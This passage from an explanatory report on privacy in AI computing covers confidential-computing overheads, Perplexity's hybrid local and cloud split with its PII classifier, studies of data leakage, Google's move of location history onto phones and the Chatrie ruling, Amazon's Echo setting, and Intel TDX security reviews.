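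Forough and colleagues give the overhead of running a model this way as 22 percent, a figure from Abdollahi and colleagues, who tested eight models for images, speech and text. The models ranged from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each model ran 25 times in an ordinary virtual machine and 25 times in a realm. Realms required 17 to 22 percent more processor instructions. The increase was largest for the two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, and was 18 percent for TinyLlama.

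Most of the extra work came from interruptions. A processor regularly pauses a virtual machine so that other programs can run, and an additional layer of trusted software has to handle the switch each time it pauses a realm. Moving data in and out of a realm sometimes took more than twice as many instructions, but this was a small part of the total.

The 22 percent is a count of instructions and is a poor guide to how long a user would wait. No CCA hardware was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used Arm's simulator, as *GuaranTEE* (2024) had done for a single small image model. The simulator does not accurately reproduce caches or memory access, which strongly affect a real chip's speed. They call the result an initial approximation and do not claim that real hardware would match it.

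Both sets of tests ran on the main processor, because CCA did not yet let a realm securely use a graphics or AI chip. If a phone normally runs its model on an AI chip, moving the model into a realm that can't use that chip could slow it by far more than 22 percent.

In Samsung's more recent measurements, Ozkan and Jeong found that a confidential virtual machine added up to 10 percent to the time a model takes to run and up to 90 percent to the time it takes to load. Passing messages in and out of the virtual machine took up to ten times as long. They used Islet, Samsung's framework for running Android services in Arm realms, on the QEMU emulator. Abdollahi and colleagues had cautioned that QEMU, like Arm's simulator, is not a tool for predicting performance, so the difference between 10 and 22 percent does not show that the technology has improved.

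Engineers can reduce some of these overheads. Ozkan and Jeong cut the loading overhead by 80 percent by placing the model in the virtual machine's memory during setup, but this works only for a single model of known size. Keeping one communication channel open avoids repeating the same checks for every message. Memory remains a constraint because even a phone with 12 to 16 GB must share it among the model, Android and the owner's apps.

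None of these tests measured AISeal, which uses pKVM rather than CCA, but they suggest what to measure once AICore runs inside the vault. For a short question about the day's schedule, the time needed to load the model could matter more than the extra time spent generating the answer, and access to the phone's AI chip could matter more than either.

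## Perplexity's split between a local model and the cloud

Some work on private documents needs a more capable model than a phone or laptop can run. On 1 September 2026 Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, launched hybrid compute, which divides a single task between models in the cloud and a smaller model on the user's Mac. The local model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its published parameters and run it. It runs under ordinary macOS, without an enclave like AISeal's. The split can keep documents from the cloud service, but not from a compromised Mac or from other programs that can observe the model running.

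### How the app divides a task

In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, a lawyer updates a draft brief using confidential case files stored on a Mac. The steps below are based on what the company told the press, mainly as Nuñez (2026) reports it in *Your files stay put*.

1. The lawyer types a request. Before the app sends it, a classifier on the Mac scans the text for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. Perplexity calls this check the Privacy Gate.
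2. A cloud model breaks the task into smaller steps. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* gives Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as examples of such models. Web research stays in the cloud, and any step that involves private files goes to an agent on the Mac.
3. The local model receives its step and reads the case files. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, said that none of the text in this part of the task goes to the cloud.
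4. If the gate finds sensitive content in something bound for the cloud, the app alerts the lawyer, who chooses whether to handle that part locally or share it.
5. The Mac sends out whatever the cloud models need for their part. In the demonstration, according to Perplexity, this was only a set of anonymised legal questions.

Deciding what is sensitive therefore involves the cloud model, the classifier and the user. The cloud model assigns steps based on the request, before the files are opened. According to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026), the classifier checks outgoing text, including tool outputs and the agent's memory and logs. The user decides only about passages the classifier flags. In a company, an administrator can set one sensitivity policy for everyone and audit a record of what leaves each device.

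The app can also hide details from the cloud model without moving the whole step to the Mac. According to Perplexity's website, quoted in Hall's *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, the app replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders, then restores the originals when the answer returns. For example, the model would see the facts of a dispute but not the client's name.

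Perplexity has published the classifier as *pplx-pii-masking*. According to its model card, it has about 600 million parameters and labels passages in nine categories, including people, addresses, dates, phone numbers and secrets. It also gives the conversation an overall sensitivity score. It can read at most 4,096 tokens at once, so the app would have to check a long contract in pieces. Because it reads only text, it could check a photographed letter only after other software had extracted the words, and it could not detect a child at the edge of a photo.

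### What outsiders have checked

Most of this account comes from Perplexity. Nuñez attended a press briefing. *Perplexity Introduces 'Hybrid Compute' for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a demonstration of three scenarios the day before the launch, but Voorhees had not tried the feature. The assurance that the lawyer's privileged information "never left the Mac" came from Perplexity staff describing their own demonstration.

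The model card gives no accuracy figures, but outsiders can test the published classifier to measure how often it misses private text. Such a test would not show how the Mac app uses the classifier's results, such as the score at which it alerts the user. To learn that, someone would have to examine what the app sends.

Staff also pointed to Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, which blocks the local agent from unauthorised actions until the user gives permission. A sandbox cannot detect whether a permitted message contains a secret, and neither can the memory boundary around AISeal's vault.

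### How much memory a local model needs

The simplest way to keep a document private would be to run the whole task on the Mac, and memory is the main obstacle. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learned in training, and the computer needs them in memory while the model runs. For *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each, the memory in bytes is

*M* = *N* × *b* / 8.

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits, known as quantisation, makes them less precise and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table applies the formula to the classifier and to larger models.

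| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion (the classifier) | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |

Perplexity offers an 8-bit version of the classifier for Macs, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, which needs slightly more than the table shows because some of its parts stay at higher precision.

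For the documents themselves, Nuñez and Voorhees list three local models: Google's small Gemma E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, and a version of the Qwen model that Perplexity trained further and recommends. Hall quotes website text that lists a different model, with 27 billion parameters, and gives 24 GB of memory as the minimum and 32 GB as the recommended amount. A 24 GB Mac can hold a 35-billion-parameter model only at fewer than six bits per weight. At four bits, the weights leave roughly 6.5 GB for macOS, other apps and the document. The Qwen model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token (the "A3B" in its name), which makes it faster, but the Mac still needs to hold all 35 billion in memory.

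The document takes memory too. As a model reads, it stores two sets of numbers for every token in each of its layers, so that it does not have to process the earlier text again for every new word. For *T* tokens, this memory is

*C* = 2 × *L* × *h* × *d* × (*b* / 8) × *T*,

where *L* is the number of layers, *h* the number of stored "heads" in each layer and *d* the count of numbers per head. Suppose a model has 32 layers, 8 heads and 128 numbers per head, at 16 bits each. Every token then takes about 131 kilobytes, and a case file of 20,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB. A multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, converts each image into tokens first. If a scanned page became 1,000 tokens, 20 scans would take another 2.6 GB, in addition to the weights of the part that processes images. Some newer designs need less because they keep this information for only part of the text.

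### What the split does to the quality of the answers

A small model that can read the private document may be more useful than a large one that cannot. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) compared the two using Llama models. On a medical test, the cloud model scored 38.7 without the private text, and the small local model scored 50.1 with it. Together, they scored 66.4. On a second test, the pair scored 85.3, 19.4 points above the better single model.

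These scores support splitting the work, but they understate how much performance is lost by keeping the text private. A fairer comparison would be the score of an ordinary cloud assistant, which would have both the larger model and the private text.

*PAPILLON* (2024) studies delegation, in which a weak local model that the user trusts must get the best possible answer from a strong remote model that the user does not trust. The local model rewrites the user's question, sends the new version to the remote model and adapts the reply. The leak is measured as the share of the pieces of private information in the original question that also appear in the rewritten version. According to *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), PAPILLON with an 8-billion-parameter local model kept the quality of the answer on 85.5 percent of questions and leaked 7.5 percent of the private information. The leak measure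 counts every piece equally, whether it is a diagnosis or a postcode.

Replacing details with stand-ins can do more damage when the task depends on those details. *Anonymizing prompts cuts OpenAI's GPT-4o mini retrieval score by 60%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that masking personal data cut GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.32 on a test of answering from retrieved documents. Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 6.9 points across 11 benchmarks. Both are older models, but part of the problem probably remains with newer ones, because no model can tell the buyer from the seller if every person in a contract becomes the same tag. Perplexity's app must keep its stand-ins distinct to restore the originals, which should avoid the worst of this problem.

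Redaction can still make answers worse when each person gets a distinct placeholder. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) numbered its placeholders so that two mentions of one person got the same one. A small model used as a judge still rated the answer to the original text better in 78 percent of 50 comparisons.

All of these tests used text. A local model that works from a scan or a recording can also misread a figure or mishear a name, and the cloud model could not correct the error without access to the original.

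### When the classifier misses a sensitive passage

If the classifier misses a sensitive passage, the app doesn't alert the user, who then can't decide what to do about it. Flagging harmless text only reduces convenience or quality somewhat.

Such a classifier could easily overlook some of the material in Perplexity's own demonstrations. In one, an agent updates a financial model using a company's confidential projections, which can be highly sensitive without containing a name, address or account number. Protection then depends on the overall sensitivity score and on the cloud model having first assigned the file to the Mac.

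Tests of similar detectors show how much accuracy varies with the kind of text. Uppala (2026), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter detector that OpenAI had released in April. Uppala reports F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (the share of flagged passages that really are private) with recall *R* (the share of private passages that the detector finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

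OpenAI's detector scored 0.855 out of a possible 1 on a general collection of synthetic personal data but only 0.464 on medical text. The much larger GPT-4o did best on medical, legal and financial text, but it runs in the cloud, so an app could not use it to decide what may leave the Mac.

Companies' own comparisons are less reliable. *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Lisbon company Opami measured a miss rate of 8.3 percent for its own detector and 59.5 percent for Google's. Opami designed the benchmark, so it also chose what counted as private.

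Agyemang and colleagues give the most detailed error rates for a system that combines local processing with redaction. They wrote 1,300 artificial prompts and marked 4,014 sensitive passages in them. On ordinary prose full of personal details, redaction alone left 15.3 percent of the passages wholly or partly readable. It missed 12.3 percent of people's names and 25.9 percent of organisations' names. A detector that works well on phone numbers can still fail on an identifier that only one company uses. Redaction missed 79.8 percent of employee numbers until the researchers added a rule for their format, after which it caught them all.

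They also tested a router, a program that decides which requests stay on the local machine. Their router sorted requests by difficulty, so its errors are only a rough guide to how well a router would sort them by sensitivity.

| Type of prompt | Handled locally | Passages exposed with local routing alone | After also redacting and rephrasing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with personal details | 94.4% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
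| Configuration files with passwords and keys | 74.7% | 24.2% | 6.4% |
| Proprietary code | 38.0% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

The 0.6 percent is low largely because the prose was built from simple templates, which the router classed as easy enough for a model with 3 billion parameters. Real requests vary more, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the local answers. The code results are probably a better guide to professional work, where the hard tasks that need a cloud model often involve the most confidential material.

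Some people remain identifiable after a detector has removed every name, such as the study's example of a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor. In a test of 20 such texts, a small judge model classified 95 percent of the originals, 95 percent of the redacted versions and all of the rephrased ones as identifying their subject. The sample is tiny, but the reason is fairly clear, since the relationship that identifies the person is often what the user is asking about. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which presents another detector, advises against relying on such a tool alone.

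### When the local model's answer reveals the secret

The split can also fail when the classifier works correctly and the file stays on the Mac. Suppose the local model reads a hospital letter and sends the cloud a request for oncologists near the patient's home with appointments in the next two weeks. The request contains no name, but the provider can see whose account sent it. Agyemang and colleagues similarly argue that removing an employer's name achieves little if the provider already has it from the bill.

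Perplexity's gate checks outgoing results as well as the original request, so a summary that repeats the patient's name should trigger an alert, but one that reveals the diagnosis in general terms is harder to catch.

*PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak in 100 medical-booking tasks. A local agent with access to the user's profile and earlier tasks asked a cloud model to find suitable providers. Without protection, 17.7 percent of the profile information leaked, and an attacker's re-identification rate was 64.3 percent. The agent included whatever might help, such as an exact address when a neighbourhood would have been enough, or calendar entries left over from another task.

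PrivScope is a filter that runs on the user's device and judges each detail by whether the cloud model needs it, which is a stricter test than whether a passage looks private. It keeps exact identifiers on the device, removes details irrelevant to the task and generalises the rest where a rough version is enough, for example by replacing a date with a week. It reduced profile leakage to zero and re-identification to 23.1 percent, and added a few seconds to each request. Task success stayed close to the unprotected level on two of the three cloud models.

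Even a perfect filter of this kind would not hide the purpose of the request, since a search for dentists implies that someone needs dental care. Seeam and colleagues treat this as unavoidable. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) tries to hide the purpose too, by having the local model disguise its questions. The paper assumes that the provider may keep the whole exchange and analyse it together, which is sensible because several harmless questions can together reveal a great deal.

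Closer cooperation between the models creates more chances for private data to leak. In one arrangement from the study of cloud-edge decoding, the local device combines both models' suggestions for each next word, then sends the chosen word to the cloud so that both models can continue. The private file never leaves the device, but the cloud receives the answer word by word.

If an app sends only sensitive steps to the Mac, a log of its routing decisions shows when the user was working on something sensitive, even if the log contains none of the text. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) studied 1.7 million real requests using routers that choose a model by cost or by subject. It tested whether someone who saw only the routing choices could pick out users who often asked medical questions. The score was the probability of ranking such a user above one who never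 asked them, where 0.5 is chance. After 20 decisions, the score was 0.71 for a cost-based router, below the main target of 0.75 that Chen had set in advance. It was 0.92 for a router that labels health questions directly, which Chen calls an upper estimate.

Chen did not test a router that separates private from ordinary requests, but such a router's choices would reveal which requests are sensitive more directly than those of a router that chooses by cost. At least six of the 11 systems in Chen's survey can record which model handled each request and which user sent it, without storing the text. Perplexity's audit record could help a company find passages that the classifier missed, but it could also show managers which employees had been handling medical or legal matters.

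## Location history moved onto phones and voice processing moved off speakers

Perplexity decides how its app divides work between a Mac and the cloud, and it can change that division in any update. Google and Amazon have made similar changes to products that people already owned. By July 2025, Google had moved its users' location histories from its servers to their phones. Amazon made a change in the opposite direction in March 2025, when it withdrew a setting that kept some Echo owners' voice recordings on their speakers.

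### What Google used to hold

Location History is an optional Google service that records where a phone has been and shows its journeys and visits as a Timeline in Google Maps. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how it worked in 2019. The service logged the phone's position about every two minutes, whether or not the owner was using the phone. By combining GPS with signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers, it could locate a phone to within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on.

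Google kept these records in a single database, which Resch in *Criminal Legal News* says was called Sensorvault internally. Malwarebytes' *Supreme Court to decide whether geofence warrants are constitutional* gives its size as 592 million accounts. Users could edit or delete their entries, but Google could read everything they left there.

Google's database of location history made a new kind of police request possible, the geofence warrant. Investigators draw a boundary around a place, choose a period and ask which phones were inside, whereas they normally start with a suspect and ask for that person's records. Google had to search essentially the whole database each time because it could not know in advance whose phones had been there. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

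The *Chatrie* case began with one of these warrants. In May 2019 an armed man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had camera footage but no name, so they asked Google for location data from devices that had been within 150 metres of the building.

1. Google supplied location data, without names, for 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery.
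2. Police picked nine of the 19 and received two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle.
3. Police picked three of the nine and received their names and contact details. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors then charged.

The extra data from the second step showed people travelling to homes, a school and a hospital. Officers had first asked for this data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

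Many requests covered far more people. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) described a warrant for seven areas of Albuquerque that would have exposed over 3,000 users, more than a thousand of whom were attending a funeral service. The data would not have included the main suspect because he had never turned on Location History. Police withdrew the warrant after Google challenged it. Google has objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, and in over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied. Google chose the examples in its brief, and courts usually seal such disputes, so it is hard to tell how typical the Albuquerque request was. But the number of unanswered objections suggests that many requests were broader than investigators were willing to defend.

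### What moved to the phone

In December 2023 Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* announced that the phone itself would store the Timeline. Google also cut the default storage period for first-time users of the service from 18 months to three. Users can choose to back up their Timeline to Google's servers, and Google says it encrypts the backup so that nobody can read it, "including Google". Google calls this end-to-end encryption but doesn't explain in the announcement where the key is kept or how a replacement phone obtains it, and those details determine whether Google could read the backup.

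Moving Location History onto phones took well over a year. 9to5Google reported that users had about six months from their first notification to decide whether to keep their data. They also lost the web version of Timeline, according to The Hacker News' *Google Maps Timeline Data to be Stored Locally on Your Device* (2024). Google told the Court that by July 2025 it had deleted or migrated every history on its servers and could no longer answer geofence warrants based on Location History.

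This protection comes mainly from splitting up the database. Each phone now has only its owner's records, so nobody can search everyone's at once. Google still writes the software that reads those records, and a government could try to make it add a search function to every phone. It could also try to make Google weaken the backups, as Britain reportedly ordered Apple to do. Either would be a much larger demand than asking Google to search a database it already had.

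Neither the announcement nor the brief mentions an enclave. The owner can open Timeline in Google Maps, so anyone who unlocks the phone can probably read it too, and so could spyware that controls the operating system.

### The Supreme Court's decision

Chatrie asked the courts to exclude the location evidence. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from a company. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police generally need a warrant to get these records. A judge may issue one only if there is good reason to expect the search to find evidence and the warrant describes the search precisely.

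The government argued that Chatrie gave up any claim to privacy by choosing to share his location with Google. Earlier rulings had let police obtain cheques from a bank and dialled numbers from a phone company on similar grounds. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location. In Kagan's view, people do not share their information in any normal sense by using a phone's ordinary functions.

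The government also argued that obtaining two hours of data was not a search because the data revealed too little. Kagan answered that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that police cannot know what the data will show until they have it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could tail the same person without a warrant. He preferred to treat the location history as Chatrie's property, which Google was holding for him as a valet holds a driver's keys.

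The Court left the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this warrant was valid. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have found the second and third steps unlawful, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge. Even if the warrant is found invalid, Chatrie may lose, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, put the chance of excluding the evidence at "virtually zero". A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have since urged the appeals court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. In October, Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that the court had scheduled a hearing.

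Alito also objected that the Court was ruling on a "now-obsolete" procedure. That is true of Google's Location History, but Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants. Google was the only company known to answer them. The Record notes that the decision could still affect older cases and companies that haven't changed their practices.

The ruling's reasoning may also apply to photographs and documents. Kagan compared location histories to the emails, documents and photographs that people keep on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. The ruling covers only phone location records, but someone who had uploaded a hospital letter to an AI assistant could use the same reasoning to argue that police need a warrant to obtain it.

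### What police can still obtain

Kagan wrote that storing location histories in the cloud "makes no real difference to the user". It makes a large difference to an investigator.

| What police want | Before the move | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every phone near a place | Google could search all accounts | Google cannot answer from Location History |
| One known person's Timeline | Google could supply it | The person's phone has it, and Google has at most an encrypted backup |
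| Rough location from a phone company | The company could supply it | No change |
| Photos, emails and documents on Google's servers | Google could supply them | No change |

Police can still search the phone, but since *Riley v. California* in 2014 they have generally needed a warrant, even after arresting the owner. In Chatrie's case they went to a judge 25 days after the robbery. With the three-month default, his phone would probably still have had the record, but without the geofence they would not have known whose phone to look for.

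On-device storage would therefore have protected both the robber and the 18 other people near the credit union. A judge can reject a request that covers a thousand mourners and approve one that covers an empty car park at night, but Google's new design blocks both. The Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work, so it is hard to say how many investigations the change has hindered.

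Phone companies' records can partly substitute for location history that has moved onto phones. In the 2018 case *Carpenter v. United States*, these records placed a suspect's phone within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Police can also request a "tower dump", which lists every device that connected to a cell tower during a given period, much like a geofence search but far less precise. A photograph stored in the cloud can also reveal where its owner was.

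### What Amazon's setting did

Amazon's change affected far fewer people. The "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting was available only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only to US users whose devices were set to English. UNB's *Amazon to end little-used echo privacy feature that prevented voice recording transfers* reports that, according to Amazon, fewer than 0.03 percent of customers used it. If Amazon counted all Echo customers, the figure is low partly because few of them had a suitable device.

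With the setting on, the speaker turned speech into text and sent the text to Amazon, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*, a summary of a podcast discussion. Amazon therefore learned what someone had asked but did not receive their voice. News reports often overstated the protection, describing the setting as keeping voice commands out of the cloud. It was still useful, because a voice reveals more about a person than a transcript does.

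On 28 March 2025, Amazon ended the option to stop Echo speakers from sending it voice recordings. In an email to affected customers, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025), it attributed the change to new generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". In a statement quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, it also said it was focusing on the privacy controls that customers used most.

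The first reason is only partly convincing. A small speaker cannot run a large language model, so Alexa's more complex answers have to come from a server. But the server could have used the text that these speakers were already sending. Amazon may have had better reasons for wanting the audio. A model that processes audio directly can use tone and pauses, which a transcript omits, and maintaining a separate system for so few customers costs money.

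### The settings that remained

Gülen (2025) reported in *Amazon just killed a vital Alexa privacy feature* that Amazon kept an option called "Don't save recordings" and switched affected users to it if they took no action. The similarly named setting that Amazon removed had kept recordings from reaching the company. With the remaining option, Amazon receives and processes recordings, and users have to trust it not to keep copies.

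This choice also turns off Alexa's personalisation features, according to The Conversation (2025). *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) lists voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, among the features lost. Apple's HomeView recognises household members by voice without sending recordings to Apple, so personalisation does not inherently require a company to store recordings, at least on newer hardware.

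After the change, a court order could cover any copy of the audio that Amazon keeps, and might require the company to keep recordings it would otherwise delete. Kagan's opinion is about what people do on their phones, so lower courts would have to decide whether the same reasoning protects recordings from a home speaker.

### How easily a company can reverse the choice

Between 27 and 29 March, Amazon stopped letting owners use the affected Echo speakers to transcribe speech locally, though the speakers' microphones and processors had not changed. Jackson wrote on 17 March that the email had gone out the previous week, which gave customers about two weeks' notice, compared with about six months from Google for Timeline. Owners who had bought an Echo for this setting could not keep the setting and go on talking to Alexa.

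Google, too, could reverse its decision to leave location histories on phones. *Chatrie* does not forbid this, but Google has a reason to avoid it, because a new central database would bring back the geofence warrants it spent years contesting. If Google collected the histories again, the ruling would generally require police to get a warrant to see them. Police already had a warrant in Chatrie's case, and Google received thousands of others, so the practical protection would depend on how narrow judges require the warrants to be.

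## Intel TDX and what its security reviews found

The largest AI models can run only on servers, and Echo speakers now send every voice request to Amazon's servers. Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature of Intel's Xeon processors, protects data on servers by running confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud offer TDX, according to CRN's *Intel*, a news report on its latest security review. Apple uses it for the part of Private Cloud Compute that runs on Google's cloud.

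TDX protects data only after it leaves the user's device. It has no effect on what a phone records, which apps can open a photo or what an app uploads.

### The trust domain and the module that guards it

Intel calls each confidential virtual machine a trust domain. The hypervisor still supplies the domain's memory and processor time, but must call the TDX module to create, run or change it.

Intel writes and signs the TDX module, which runs in a special processor mode, in a region of memory that neither the hypervisor nor attached devices can reach. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the module as essentially a second hypervisor, placed between the trust domain and the host's own hypervisor. Android's pKVM has a similar role on a phone.

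Each trust domain has its own memory encryption key. The hypervisor chooses a numbered slot for the key, but the module sets the key in the hardware, so the hypervisor never has it. The memory controller encrypts the trust domain's data with this key and, before the trust domain reads the data back, checks whether anyone has altered it.

A trust domain needs some memory that the host can read, because its network traffic and disk files pass through the host. The domain's operating system marks those pages as shared, and its software must encrypt anything private before putting it there. In the example of the photographed letter, the encrypted photo arrives in shared memory, and the service should decrypt it only in private memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TDX does not encrypt a trust domain's disk automatically, so the service has to set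 this up.

For attestation, the trust domain requests a report from the module. The report contains a measurement of the trust domain's initial contents, and further registers record the software loaded during startup, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*. The report also lists settings, such as whether the host may debug the trust domain or move it to another server. A small SGX enclave on the same machine signs the report, and the signed report is called a quote. The signature can be traced back to Intel, the root of trust.

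### What Intel treats as hostile

Intel's threat model assumes an attacker may control the hypervisor, the host operating system, the firmware that starts the machine and every other virtual machine on it, including other trust domains. Users still have to trust the processor, the TDX module, the Intel-signed code that loads it and the enclave that signs quotes.

TDX is designed to keep data secret and unaltered, but not to keep the service running. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* that a host can always refuse to supply memory or processor time. If it does, someone who asked for an explanation of a hospital letter might get no answer, but the host would not learn what the letter said.

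TDX covers only some physical attacks. According to Aktas and colleagues, it should resist an attacker who captures the contents of the memory chips or alters data on its way to them, but it has no defence against one who puts back old encrypted data. Swidowski and colleagues did not review side channels that reveal memory access patterns. Of two published attacks, TEE.fail uses physical access and TDXRay uses side channels.

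### Google's 2023 review

Google planned to sell TDX machines to its cloud customers and wanted to check Intel's work first. Engineers from Google Cloud and Project Zero, Google's security research team, reviewed version 1.0 for nine months before its release. They examined 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten vulnerabilities. Intel fixed them before the processors went into production, and published the source code of the TDX module and its loaders so that others could look for more.

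The most serious flaw was in the code that starts TDX. This code mishandled interruptions as it returned control to untrusted software. An attacker who controlled the host could have run their own code in the privileged mode and compromised every trust domain on the machine.

Aktas and colleagues had no test machine and no access to the hardware design. They also could not see the source code of MCHECK, an Intel program that checks the machine's configuration before TDX starts. A flaw in MCHECK could undermine the security of everything that loads after it.

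### The 2026 review and its worst finding

Version 1.5 added live migration, which moves a running trust domain to another physical server so that a cloud company can do maintenance without interrupting customers. It also allowed a trust domain to contain smaller virtual machines. Google's engineers spent five months of 2025 examining the new code, with Intel's help and, this time, a TDX machine to test. They found five vulnerabilities. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the project, reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

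The worst vulnerability involved debug mode, which lets developers inspect a faulty trust domain by giving the host full access to its private memory. A phone should refuse to send data to a trust domain with this mode switched on. But during a migration, a hostile host could switch debug mode on after the trust domain had passed attestation and received users' data. The module checked the settings as they arrived but didn't recheck them once all were in place, so it didn't detect the change.

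The module controls access to each trust domain's memory, so once it treated the trust domain as open to debugging, it would have let the host read everything without breaking any encryption. The attacker needed control of the hypervisor, and TDX is designed to stop an attacker who has that control. A single machine could act as both ends of the migration, so the attacker didn't need a second server.

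Intel fixed the flaw by making the module record when a migration begins and block the conflicting way of setting up the trust domain until the migration ends. Only trust domains that allowed migration were vulnerable, and a trust domain's quote shows whether it allows migration. Google had never enabled live migration for TDX on its production servers.

The other four vulnerabilities could leak the module's own memory. They scored between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 10 for severity, while the worst vulnerability scored 7.9. Intel released the fixes between September and December 2025, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

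### How much confidence the reviews justify

The reviews are good evidence that TDX had serious flaws and that Intel repaired the ones it learned about, but much weaker evidence of how many remain. Microsoft and Intel had already published a review of version 1.5, including live migration, that found several vulnerabilities, but Google's engineers still found one that defeated the protection completely. On 11 August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed further flaws in TDX firmware that could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a trust domain's memory. Google had already updated its servers.

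The steady growth of the trusted code is part of the difficulty. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module, about 8,000 of them definitions and tables. The additions are more than three times the size of pKVM's entire privileged code. The migration code is in the module on every machine, so customers who never use migration still depend on it. Swidowski and colleagues recommend letting a host switch off unused features for the whole machine and showing this in the quote.

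They also recommend rewriting the module in a language such as Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Rust would have prevented several of the flaws they found, but probably not the worst one, which was a mistake in the order of checks.

Google's engineers could not get the source code of MCHECK for either of their reviews, and Microsoft's review excluded it. According to Intel's report on the Microsoft review, the security of all the components examined depends on MCHECK being secure.

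Neither of Google's reviews was fully independent, since Google sells TDX machines and Intel helped with both. But Google published the technical details, which outsiders can check against Intel's public code. In the second review, Google's engineers found the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro useful for narrowing the search. However, it produced false reports and could not process the whole module at once. More capable models may well find further flaws, and attackers can run them on the same public code.

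### How a phone can tell that a server has the fix

Each trusted component of TDX has a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a security problem. The quote includes these numbers. If component *i* has version *v*ᵢ and the phone requires at least *r*ᵢ, the phone should send data only if

*v*ᵢ ≥ *r*ᵢ for every component *i*.

After a serious flaw is found, Intel can begin a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. It publishes new required versions, and anyone who then checks a quote from an unpatched server sees that the server is out of date.

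Cloud companies need months to test an update and install it safely, so out-of-date results are relatively common after a recovery. Intel acknowledges this, and that services may have to accept such results within limits to stay open. For the 2025 flaws, Intel planned to start the recovery only after it made them public on 10 February 2026. Until the recovery started, Intel's published requirements would have given a phone no basis for rejecting an unpatched server.

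A quote can also become outdated. If a cloud company updates a running server, new quotes don't show the change until the signing enclave restarts, and the trust domain receives no signal to request another one. The same is true after a migration. An app that checks a server once and keeps the connection open for days could rely on old information, so it should request a fresh quote regularly.

The assistant's user has little control over any of this. Swidowski and colleagues write that customers must decide whether an environment is trustworthy enough, and here the customer is the company that runs the assistant. Its developers choose the minimum versions and decide whether the app rejects trust domains that allow debugging or migration. They also depend on the software that checks quotes. In August 2026, Intel (2026) fixed a flaw in its own quote-checking library that could leave customers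 with too little detail to verify a server's security.

### Extending the protection to a graphics chip

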